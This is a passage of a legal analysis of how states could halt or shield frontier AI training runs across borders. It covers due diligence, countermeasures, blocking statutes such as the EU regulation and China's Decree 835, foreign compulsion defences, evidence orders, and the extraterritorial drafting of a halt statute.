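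*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* is less favorable to B because it bases the duty to regulate AI partly on precaution, which it considers a general principle of international law. On that view, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state for postponing action against an irreversible danger. Just Security takes a similar view of AI agents, but says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the agents' development.

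Lawyers still dispute the status and content of the precautionary principle, so B could contest the argument. But it would be hard to defend a rule that required B to control a smelter's fumes but let it ignore credible evidence that a model might kill people in A. B probably has some duty to investigate and reduce such a risk.

That duty does not necessarily require B to stop the run. The 2001 articles require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* explains that a state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee that no harm will occur. B could meet the duty by inspecting the data centre, requiring safety tests and consulting A before it licenses the run. If A and B still disagreed after fair consultations, the articles would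 let B go ahead, as long as it took A's interests into account. B would be in a much weaker position if it had licensed the run without looking at the evidence.

### If B fails in its duty

If host state B breached an obligation, state A would have a claim against B, but the breach would not by itself give A authority over the company or its engineers. Otherwise A could decide that B's safety rules were inadequate and then replace them with its own.

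The Trail smelter illustrates the difference. The tribunal could order Canada to pay damages and set limits on the smelter's operation because both governments had agreed to arbitration. Decades later, American regulators applied their own law to slag the smelter had dumped into the Columbia River. In 2006 a US appeals court allowed this because the slag was leaking pollutants on American soil, without relying on any failure by Canada.

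Some scholars would give priority to the state most closely connected with a problem and let others act only if that state is unwilling or unable to. This could help rank A and B if both already had a basis for jurisdiction. But Krisch objects that this approach does not work when governments want different things. B may be able to stop the training but have decided that it is safe enough.

B's breach would still help A in other ways. The *Nicaragua* judges protected a state's domestic policy only if the policy violated no international obligation, so B could no longer say that the matter was entirely its own. A could also take countermeasures, temporarily breaking an obligation it owes B in order to make B comply. It might suspend a trade concession or, more controversially, pause the data centre remotely.

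A would normally have to ask B to comply first. Its response would have to be proportionate, avoid force and be reversible as far as possible, so it could not destroy the chips. And if a court later found that B had met its duty, A would itself be responsible for an unlawful act. (The plea of necessity does not require a breach by B, but its conditions are stricter.)

More states might be able to hold B responsible if B owed the duty to all of them. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the International Court of Justice described the duties to protect the climate as owed to all states. A similar duty for catastrophic AI risk would let a state complain before it suffered any injury itself. It is less clear that such a state could take countermeasures. In *Nicaragua*, the Court reserved them for the victims of the conduct at issue and rejected an American claim to act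 on the victims' behalf.

A could also sue B in that court if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. The case would probably take years and the training run takes four months, so for a single run an interim order could matter more than the final judgment. The court can issue a binding interim order within weeks if it finds that the right A claims is plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

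## Blocking statutes

B can order companies on its territory to ignore A's halt statute without waiting for an international court. A blocking statute is a law that forbids people to comply with a specified foreign law or order. States have mostly used these laws against American competition claims and sanctions, but B could use one to protect a training run.

### What a blocking statute contains

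In the 1970s, American claimants sued British and other foreign companies over an alleged uranium cartel. US competition law lets private claimants recover three times their loss, which the British government considered excessive, especially for conduct outside the United States. Parliament responded with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980.

Under the UK's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a minister can forbid people who do business in the UK to obey a foreign trade measure that applies outside the foreign state's territory and threatens British trading interests. The minister can also forbid them to give a foreign court documents held outside that court's country. Anyone who disobeys can be fined.

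British courts may not enforce a foreign judgment for multiple damages. A British company that has already paid such damages can often recover the part that exceeds the claimant's loss. If an American court tripled the damages for a $10 million loss to $30 million and the company paid in full, it could sue the claimant in Britain for $20 million.

The fourth usual part of a blocking statute is permission to comply with the foreign law in cases of hardship. The British minister can make a ban on compliance subject to conditions, including official consent. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, has a more formal procedure, under which the European Commission can authorise a company to obey a foreign law if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. The Commission authorised the securities depository Clearstream to comply with US sanctions on Iran. A German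 company indirectly owned by the Iranian state challenged the decision and lost in the EU's General Court in 2023.

The EU adopted its regulation in 1996 against American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated its list of covered laws in 2018 after President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran. Unlike the British ban, the regulation applies without a minister's order. It forbids EU companies to comply with the listed laws, even through a subsidiary or by deliberately doing nothing. EU courts do not recognise judgments based on those laws, and companies can recover their losses from whoever caused them.

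The right to recover losses works best against a private claimant with property in the blocking state, so it would help little against A's halt statute. If A's government fined the data-centre operator, state immunity would probably prevent B's courts from ordering A to repay the fine.

### *Bank Melli* and unexplained terminations

A company can often obey a foreign law without admitting it, for example by ending a contract and giving no reason. The European Court of Justice considered this problem in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021).

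Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list and threatened to penalise foreigners who dealt with it. Within two weeks, Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts. It also cancelled the contracts of at least four other companies in Germany with links to Iran. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

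The judges held that the EU ban applied even though no American court or agency had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. The judges shifted the burden because customers can rarely find out why a company ended their contract.

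A national court may then annul the termination, but the result must be proportionate. The German court had to weigh the aims of the EU regulation against the losses Telekom might suffer in the United States and how likely those losses were. Telekom's failure to ask the Commission for permission to comply could also count against it.

If B had a similar rule, a data-centre operator that cancelled the developer's contract a week after A's halt order would have to explain why it did so. The cancellation might still stand if continuing the contract would ruin the operator.

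### China's 2021 rules and the five refiners

China has two main blocking instruments, which cover different disputes. The older one, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), covers foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company that faces such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days.

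The ministry can then order people not to accept, carry out or observe the foreign measure. A Chinese company may ask for an exemption, and the ministry should normally decide within 30 days. If someone complies with the foreign measure anyway and harms a Chinese company, that company can sue for compensation. Unlike the British and EU laws, the rules also let the government support Chinese companies that suffer significant losses from obeying the order.

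The ministry issued its first order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026, after more than five years without one, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese refiners, including Hengli Petrochemical's Dalian refinery, over alleged dealings in Iranian oil. The order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This was a typical use of the rules, because the American measures penalised Chinese companies for trade with Iran.

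### How Decree 835 works

Decree 835, the State Council regulation of April 2026 that also asserts China's own jurisdiction abroad, is broader than the 2021 rules because it can cover a foreign measure that does not involve a third country. However, CTILS notes that under Article 19 officials should still apply the 2021 rules first to restrictions on third-country trade.

The Justice Ministry leads the process of identifying improper foreign measures, and any organisation or individual can suggest one. It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, whether the measure harms China or its citizens, and any "other factors". Liang reports in *How China is reinforcing its 'legal shield' against foreign pressure* that the European Chamber of Commerce in China objected to the decree's "broad scope, vague language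 and wide discretion". The criticism seems fair because the ministry does not have to give the legal questions more weight than China's interests.

If the ministry finds a measure improper, it may publish an announcement that bars anyone from carrying out the measure or helping to do so. In special circumstances, Chinese citizens and organisations can ask for permission to comply. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) infers from the wording that the ban binds foreign companies but that they cannot apply for permission, although their Chinese subsidiaries can.

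An announcement exposes a company to lawsuits, because Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and organisations seek compensation from anyone who harms them by carrying out the measure. According to CTILS, an announcement does not by itself expose the company to administrative penalties.

Before the government can impose penalties, the Justice Ministry normally has to issue a prohibition order, which tells particular people or organisations to stop particular conduct. If they disobey, the government can fine them, exclude them from public contracts, restrict their trade and data transfers, and limit their travel into or out of China. The order under the 2021 rules has the same name in the official English translation, but it is addressed to the public, and the only penalties for breaking it are a warning, an instruction to correct the conduct and a fine.

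The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure. China can refuse them visas, freeze their Chinese assets and forbid people in China to deal with them. It can extend these restrictions to organisations they control or help to run.

Lawyers disagree about whom the list puts at risk. CTILS's commentators expect it to be used mainly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers. Debevoise thinks the word "promote" could cover lobbyists, but also sees a risk to companies that carry out foreign measures. If B had a similar list, a campaign group that persuaded A to pass its halt statute might be at greater risk than a company that reluctantly obeyed it.

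### Nuctech and JD.com

China has used Decree 835 against two EU investigations into whether Chinese subsidies distorted competition in Europe. The first concerned Nuctech, a partly state-owned maker of security scanners. In April 2024, Commission officials searched its offices in Warsaw and Rotterdam and asked for emails stored in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries argued that handing over the emails could break Chinese law, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

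On 15 May 2026 China's Justice Ministry declared the European Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech improper. In *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) expect other foreign regulators to risk the same declaration if they demand documents held in China without a genuine link.

The second decision, on 19 August, concerned JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics retailer Ceconomy. A ministry spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information" located in China, according to *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

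The decision was broadly worded, but CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out that it neither disputed the EU's power to review the deal nor tried to stop the whole investigation. The decision also did not specify which requests were unnecessary, so a Chinese bank or supplier questioned by the EU has to guess whether it may answer. By late August, China had published no prohibition order or Malicious Entity listing under the decree.

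### No order against the American chip rules

China does not appear to have used either instrument against American AI or chip controls by early December 2026. On 17 November, the day after the United States announced its rule on rented chips, China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither ministry announced a blocking order. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) reports that a US government advisory of 30 November listed only the two EU cases under Decree 835.

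China has responded to other American technology restrictions in different ways. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that in August China banned six US entities from dealing with anyone in the country because they had supported sanctions over Xinjiang, and tightened controls on drone exports to the United States.

A blocking order would be a poor response to the chip rule. The rule stops Chinese companies from renting chips in countries such as Malaysia, so the 2021 rules would probably apply first. China could tell its companies not to observe the American restriction, but they would still need a data centre operator willing to serve them. A Malaysian operator with no business in China could ignore the order, and would probably care more about keeping its supply of Nvidia chips. The order would be a more serious threat to an operator that also ran data centres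 in China.

### B forbids the operator to stop

Suppose the data-centre operator in B is a subsidiary of a cloud company in A. A orders the operator to halt the run, and B forbids it to obey. A supplier in D provides the software that divides the work among the chips and has customers in both A and B.

The operator can continue and risk A's penalties, or stop and risk B's. Suppose, as an illustration, that A would fine it $500 million for continuing and has a 60% chance of collecting the money. The expected cost of disobeying A is

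0.6 × $500 million = $300 million.

If the operator stops, B can fine it $20 million and the developer can claim $300 million in compensation. But the contract lets the operator end the service without giving reasons, so B and the developer must prove that it stopped because of A's order. If they have a 25% chance of proving this, the expected cost is

0.25 × $320 million = $80 million.

The operator would save money by stopping and keeping quiet. A rule like the one in *Bank Melli* might raise the chance of proof to 75% and the expected cost of stopping to $240 million, but that would still be cheaper than continuing. B would have to raise the total penalty above $400 million, or threaten something worse than a fine, such as taking away the operator's licence.

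The operator could also ask B for permission to comply. B would probably refuse, because it made the order to keep this run going. A state can more easily give permission when a sanctions law is involved, because one bank's compliance does not defeat the whole policy.

The parent has less choice. Its directors live in A, and A can punish them if they let the subsidiary continue or send it the software keys it needs. B can freeze the parent's property in B, including its shares in the subsidiary, or a court in B can appoint an administrator, as a French court did with Fruehauf-France. The parent will probably obey A and accept the loss of one data centre. If it instead sells the subsidiary to a buyer in B who will finish the run, A may treat the sale as assistance.

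The supplier in D is a national of neither A nor B, but either state can shut it out of its market by blacklisting it, A for continuing to supply its software and B for withdrawing it. If its contract expires soon, its best option would be to wait and then decline to renew for commercial reasons. Under a law like Decree 835, it might be unable to ask B for permission to comply with A's rules unless it had a subsidiary in B.

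B's order has the strongest legal basis when it binds the operator, which is B's national and acts on B's territory. An order that forbids the parent in A or the supplier in D to obey A's statute regulates conduct outside B, so B needs a genuine connection with that conduct, just as A does for conduct its statute regulates abroad.

### Can the operator plead compulsion?

If A prosecutes the operator, the operator will argue that B's law compelled its conduct, a defence American courts call foreign state compulsion. In a 1970 competition case, a federal court in Delaware accepted it as a complete defence for oil companies that had refused to supply a customer because the Venezuelan government had forbidden the sales. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to fix their export prices.

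Under the current Restatement, a court may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty, but it does not have to. An operator that lobbied state B for the blocking order, or a developer that chose B because B promised to issue one, would struggle to show the good faith that the defence requires.

The wording of B's order also matters. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), executives charged over sales to Cuba argued that Canadian, British and EU blocking laws had compelled the sales. The judge rejected the defence because those laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. Similarly, if B only forbids the operator to obey A, the operator can still stop the run for its own reasons, and A's courts could hold that B has not compelled it to train anything. To give the operator a good defence, B must order it to continue the run.

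The defence would rarely help the parent, because B cannot compel what its directors do in A.

If A's courts accepted the defence too easily, any host state could defeat the halt statute by issuing a short order. But if they never accepted it, they would punish a technician in B for obeying the law where she lives. A court could reasonably excuse her and still punish a company that moved its training to B after A passed the statute, since only the company chose to put itself under conflicting laws.

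### Orders for evidence

State A also needs the operator's records to show who launched the run and how many operations it has used. State B can forbid the operator to hand them over, much as China did in the Nuctech and JD.com cases.

The leading American judgment is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987). A French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980, and the injured people sued its two manufacturers, both owned by the French state. The manufacturers refused to produce documents held in France. They argued that the claimants had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts ask foreign authorities for help obtaining evidence, and that a French blocking statute made it a crime to send the documents directly.

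The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Convention was optional and that a foreign blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence. Before issuing such an order, a court should consider how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and how far each state's interests would suffer.

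Under this test, A could probably obtain an order for the logs of the training run. The request is specific, the logs are essential, and there may be no copy outside the data centre. The logs' origin in B counts against A, as does B's interest in protecting a project it has licensed. A demand for the developer's entire email archive would be much harder to justify.

An order to produce records is useful only if the operator has something to lose in state A. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that refused to produce records about North Korean transactions, although they said Chinese law forbade it. Over a four-month training run, such fines would total about $6 million, which the developer could easily pay for the operator. In a civil case, A's court could instead assume the missing logs would show a run above the threshold. It could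 hardly convict an engineer on that assumption, because the prosecution has to prove her guilt.

American judges also ask whether the foreign state punishes people in practice for complying with American court orders. The only well-known conviction under the French statute dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit. Such a small risk gives a court little reason to excuse a company from complying. B would have to enforce its ban for A's courts to take it seriously.

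### Do companies obey blocking statutes?

The record of the EU statute is discouraging for B. In May 2018 the French oil company Total warned that it would leave a large gas project in Iran unless the United States gave it a waiver, because American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. It left in August, the month the EU extended its blocking statute to the renewed American sanctions. EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €18 billion in 2018 to about €5 billion in 2019.

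Much of that fall was in oil imports, and some companies would have left a shrinking market anyway. Compliance with the foreign law is also hard to measure, because companies that obey it have good reason to give a different explanation. But the pattern is unsurprising given the penalties. The maximum German fine for breaking the EU statute is €500,000, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating American sanctions.

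Blocking statutes have had some success when the blocking state enforced them or used them to bargain. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans before its sale to an American investor. Austria began proceedings against the bank, and the bank obtained American permission to take the customers back. The EU statute also supported European pressure over the American law on Cuba, and until 2019 US presidents suspended the part of that law that allowed lawsuits against foreign investors.

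China can put more pressure on companies than the EU has, because it can combine a large market with travel bans and asset freezes. The US government warns that complying with American law has become riskier for companies in China, according to Scripps News' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026), which is some evidence that the threat is credible. But Debevoise notes that China has used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely, and the order on the five refiners is too recent to show whether banks will keep serving them.

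A criminal halt statute could change how companies choose, because directors would risk prison and not just a fine that a large company can treat as a business cost. Directors who live in A, or want to travel there, would probably insist on stopping the run even if B were the larger market. Staff who live in B and face prison there for stopping it would have the opposite incentive. The decision might then depend less on market size than on where the people who control the machines live.

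An operator would also find it harder to stop quietly. A bank can turn away one Iranian customer without anyone noticing, but the developer will know within minutes if ten thousand chips stop. The developer can then tell B's government, which can send officials to the data centre and put someone else in charge. B needs only one operator with enough skilled staff to finish the run, whereas the EU tried to change how a whole industry behaved on trade with Iran.

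## Drafting a halt statute that reaches abroad

B needs a blocking order only if A's halt statute covers the training run in B. Even if international law lets A regulate the run, A's own courts may read the statute as applying only within A's territory. American courts have developed a detailed test for this question, so suppose that A's courts use the same one.

### The American two-step test

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American courts read a federal statute as applying only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. If it has not, the courts then ask whether the case involves a domestic application of the statute.

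The Supreme Court set out this method in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors lost money on the bank's shares when it wrote down the value of a mortgage business in Florida. They sued under American securities law, alleging that the business's managers had manipulated the figures. The Court found no clear indication that the law covered foreign deals, so it looked for the "focus" of the provision. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the Court decided that the focus was the purchase or sale of the shares, not the fraud. The investors had bought their shares in Australia, so they lost the case, even though much of the alleged deception had taken place in Florida.

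In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court applied the test to each provision separately. RICO, a statute against organised crime, builds on a long list of other offences. Some expressly cover foreign conduct, and at least one can only happen abroad. The Court thought this clear enough to extend RICO's criminal prohibitions abroad as far as those offences reach. But it read the section that lets private victims sue as covering only injuries suffered in the United States. The drafter of a halt statute therefore has to settle the reach of the inspection powers and penalties as well as the ban.

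The latest case is *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of radio remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from a former distributor that used its trademarks around the world, mostly in Europe. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the judgment. Although the trademark statute applied to "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", the Court held that even an express reference to foreign commerce does not extend a law abroad.

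The justices split five to four on the second step. The majority required the conduct relevant to the statute's focus to take place in the United States. The other four would have let Hetronic recover for foreign conduct that was likely to confuse American consumers.

Suppose A's statute provides that no person may train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The Supreme Court has held that general words such as "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption, and "no person" is no clearer. A could argue at the second step that the statute's focus is the safety of people in A. The four justices might accept that, but the majority would ask where the training took place. If nobody in A had launched or directed the run, A would lose, no matter how much danger the run posed to its people.

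### *Bowman* and the *Charming Betsy*

Courts make an exception for some crimes against the government. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), several men had planned to charge the US government for 1,000 tons of fuel oil in Rio de Janeiro when its ship took on only 600. The fraud statute did not mention foreign conduct, but the Supreme Court applied it anyway, reasoning that a government has to protect itself from fraud wherever it occurs. For crimes against private people, such as murder or burglary, the Court expected Congress to extend the law abroad expressly. It left open whether the statute bound a British member of the group, whom the authorities had not yet arrested.

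A ban on training models to break into A's government computers would fit this exception. A general halt statute protects the whole public, so it looks more like a law against murder. A could reply that an uncontrolled model might destroy the government too, but that argument is risky because in 2013 a federal appeals court in New York confined *Bowman* to laws that protect the government's right to defend itself.

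A second rule of interpretation can narrow a statute further. Judges should not read a statute as violating international law if another reading is possible. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1804, after an American warship seized the schooner *Charming Betsy* for breaking a ban on trade with France. The Court held that the ban did not cover the schooner's owner, who was born in Connecticut but had sworn allegiance to the Danish king and lived on a Danish island.

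Under this rule, a court could read "any person" in A's statute as anyone with a genuine connection to A. But the rule applies only to unclear words. If A's legislature expressly covered foreigners in B with no link to A, an American-style court would apply the statute even if it broke international law, and B would have to raise the breach with A's government.

### How Congress has extended laws abroad

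Congress has sometimes rewritten a statute after a court read it narrowly. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the federal law against employment discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an American company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law the same year to cover US citizens who work abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog notes two exceptions, one for discrimination that the host country's law requires and one for foreign employers that no American company controls.

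The Microsoft Ireland case raised a problem much like that of an engineer who trains a model remotely. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails of a suspected drug trafficker. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, although its staff could retrieve them from the United States. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft. It found that the 1986 Stored Communications Act focused on the privacy of stored messages, and that the intrusion would take place in Ireland, where the messages were stored.

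The government appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. A month later, before the justices had decided, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they possess or control, whether it is "within or outside of the United States". That clause settled the dispute, which had lasted more than four years. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot. The Act also lets a provider ask a court to cancel some demands that conflict with the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States.

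Congress was less careful in July 2010, a month after *Morrison*, when it gave courts "jurisdiction" over fraud cases brought by the government that involve significant conduct in the United States or a foreseeable effect there. *Morrison* had treated a statute's reach as a question of what the statute prohibits, not of which cases a court may hear. Defendants could therefore argue that the amendment had changed nothing, and no appeals court rejected that argument until 2019. A should extend the prohibition itself, not just its courts' power to hear cases.

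### California and New York

Two American states already regulate frontier developers, though neither forbids training. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The act defines a "frontier developer" as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

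This definition has no geographical limit, so as written it covers the company in B even if the company has never dealt with anyone in California. A court would probably not apply it that far. The federal presumption does not govern state statutes, but California's highest court applies a similar one. The duty to publish a report when releasing a new model would more clearly bind the company if it offered the model to Californians.

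New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Under the New York wording, coverage depends on the model's links to the state, not on where the developer is based. If the company trained its model in B and sold it in New York, the Act would apply. It might also apply if a single engineer in Manhattan wrote part of the training code, because "in part" has no minimum. That reach seems tolerable for a disclosure law, but such a small link would be a weak basis for halting everyone else's work.

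MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit could help New York defend its law against challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars American states from burdening commerce with other states or countries too heavily. California's omission of such a limit may matter less than it seems, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever farmers raise them.

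### Federal bills

None of the federal bills on frontier AI appears to have become law by early December 2026, and most are vague about foreign training. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that September, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model for use in "interstate or foreign commerce" until it met safety criteria. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, uses nearly the same phrase in its title but mentions development as well as deployment. After *Abitron*, that phrase would not extend either bill to a model that a foreign company trains in B and never offers to Americans.

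The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mentions foreign countries only once, where it would let officials investigate "within the United States and, consistent with applicable law, outside the United States". The provision on shutdown orders has no such wording. A court could infer that Congress had considered foreign reach and granted it only for investigations. If an American company ran its model on machines in B, the government would have to argue, as it did against Microsoft, that the company could carry out the order from within the United States. The bill also covers only companies that make their models available to others, so it would not apply to a model that the developer kept to itself.

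Sanders and Casar's ban has the broadest aim. Under their summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". But the summary's phrase "anywhere in the world" describes a foreign-policy goal, not the scope of the ban. If the bill is no more explicit about where the ban applies, a court would probably confine it to the United States. Roll Call reported in September that the bill did not yet have a number, so its sponsors still had time to clarify its reach.

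A halt statute could borrow from the American law against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which the summary already cites as a comparison for the proposed prison terms. That law applies to any person "inside or outside of the United States", then lists the links that bring an offence within US jurisdiction, such as an American offender or an American victim abroad.

In March, Sanders also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction of new data centres. Because it regulates buildings, nobody would expect it to stop construction in B. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* also describes a ban on exporting AI chips and other computing hardware to certain countries, and the bill's effect abroad would come from that ban.

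### Emergency economic powers

An American president might be able to act without waiting for Congress. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and can then block or regulate many kinds of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A dangerous training run in B could qualify as such a threat.

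Under the Act, the person or property must be "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The president could freeze the company's American assets and forbid Americans to finance it or sell it computing services. A foreigner who caused an American to break these rules could also be liable. But the Act gives the president no clear power to make the training itself a crime for an engineer in B who has no dealings with the United States.

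Since January 2025, the US Treasury has used the Act to bar Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Americans must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making such investments.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that these powers do not include imposing tariffs, although the Act mentions regulating imports. The Act also protects trade in "informational materials", so a developer that published its weights could argue that the president may not block them.

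### The British approach

British courts also presume that Parliament intends its laws to apply only within the United Kingdom, and the presumption is stronger when a law would bind foreigners abroad. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. When an officer of the American parent came to London for a meeting, investigators handed her a notice demanding documents held in the United States.

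The High Court upheld the notice, reasoning that the power covered a foreign company with a sufficient connection to the United Kingdom. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute contained no such test and the judges would not write one into it. Parliament could have given investigators this power over foreign companies but had not.

British judges look at a statute's wording, purpose and context to decide whom Parliament meant to cover, rather than using the American "focus" test. Parliament can settle the question in advance, as it did in the Bribery Act 2010. The Act punishes British citizens and companies for bribery anywhere. Its separate offence of failing to prevent bribery applies to any company that does part of its business in the United Kingdom, wherever the company was formed.

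British courts cannot strike down a halt statute if Parliament's words are clear. They can declare that it is incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament or a minister changes it. A foreign engineer would therefore have more to gain from arguing about what the statute means than about whether it is valid.

### A model clause for state A

State A could combine separate hooks, each of which connects the ban to A in a different way:

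1. A "covered run" is any training of an AI model, anywhere in the world, that takes place after this Act comes into force and for which the developer has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, counting all training of the same model.
2. Without a licence from A's AI agency:
   - (a) no person in A may launch, direct or finance a covered run, wherever the machines are;
   - (b) no citizen of A, wherever she is, may launch or direct a covered run or knowingly assist one;
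   - (c) no company formed or headquartered in A may carry out a covered run anywhere, or allow a company it controls to do so;
   - (d) no person may supply users in A with a model produced by a covered run, wherever the developer trained it;
   - (e) no person outside A may continue a covered run after the agency has sent her credible evidence that it puts A's population or essential services in specific and grave danger, unless she has removed that danger.
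3. Paragraph 2(e) applies only as far as international law permits.
4. A person who acts outside A has a defence to a charge under 2(b), 2(c) or 2(e) if local law required her conduct under threat of a serious penalty and she did nothing to bring that requirement about.
5. Paragraph 2(b) binds citizens outside A from the ninetieth day after publication of this Act.
6. If a court holds a paragraph invalid, or invalid as applied to some people or places, all other paragraphs and applications remain in force.

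The words "intends to use", which California and New York also use, let A act as soon as a run starts. A would have to prove the plan, for example from a contract that reserves chips for four months. California and New York also count later training of a model toward the total. Without this rule, the company could train a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations and stay below the limit by performing 0.9 × 10^26 in B and the same number in D.

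### What each hook adds

Paragraph (a) covers the engineers, directors and investors in A. Because the forbidden act takes place in A, the paragraph would apply even without the words "anywhere in the world", and a court would apply it even under the majority's test in *Abitron*. It no longer covers those people once they leave A, which is why A needs paragraph (b).

The phrase "wherever she is" in (b) meets the first step of the American test, and A's authority over its citizens makes a challenge under international law unlikely to succeed. A citizen would be more likely to dispute what counts as assistance. An accountant who pays the company's electricity bill is helping the run in some sense, so A should issue guidance on whether ordinary services count.

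Paragraph (c) also covers the company itself, including the work of its foreign engineers. It puts the duty on a parent in A rather than on its subsidiary in B, because A's claim to jurisdiction over a foreign subsidiary is disputed. The parent may still argue that it could not control a subsidiary that a court in B had placed under an administrator. A court in A should accept that argument if the parent honestly tried to stop the run.

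Paragraph (d) reaches foreign developers with no staff or owners in A, but only if somebody supplies their model there. It resembles the securities law in *Morrison* because it regulates a transaction at home and treats the earlier conduct abroad only as a condition. Opponents would more likely attack it under trade agreements than under the presumption against extraterritoriality.

Only paragraph (e) could stop a foreign company that keeps its model in B, but it is also by far the most likely to fail. It must rely on the effects doctrine or the protective principle, and both are uncertain for a risk that has not yet caused harm. Because (e) requires specific evidence, it does not cover every large run in the world. Clause 3 lets a court narrow it further without having to choose between breaking international law and ignoring the statute. But clause 3 also creates uncertainty, because an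 engineer in B cannot easily know how far international law permits A to go, so A should apply it to (e) alone.

### Notice and fairness to foreign defendants

The Kill Switch bill offers a workable timetable for challenging orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A similar procedure would suit a training run, because the company can save the weights, pause the chips and resume later, so it would lose time and rent to a mistaken order but keep the model.

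The warning under (e) is harder to deliver. Some governments consider it an infringement of their sovereignty when foreign officials serve legal documents directly on people in their territory. A could send the evidence through B's government, which would also give B a chance to stop the run itself.

Foreign defendants could also rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), an appeals court upheld the convictions of foreign arms dealers who had agreed to sell weapons for use against Americans in Colombia. The court held that the defendants did not need to know they could face trial in the United States, as long as they would have understood that their conduct was criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere.

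An engineer whose work is legal in B, and perhaps everywhere else outside A, has no such understanding. She would know from A's written warning that A considers the run a crime, but she could fairly ask why a letter from a foreign agency should change what she may do at home. A would have a better answer if she had targeted A or worked there. A should probably reserve prosecutions under (e) for the people who decide to continue the run.

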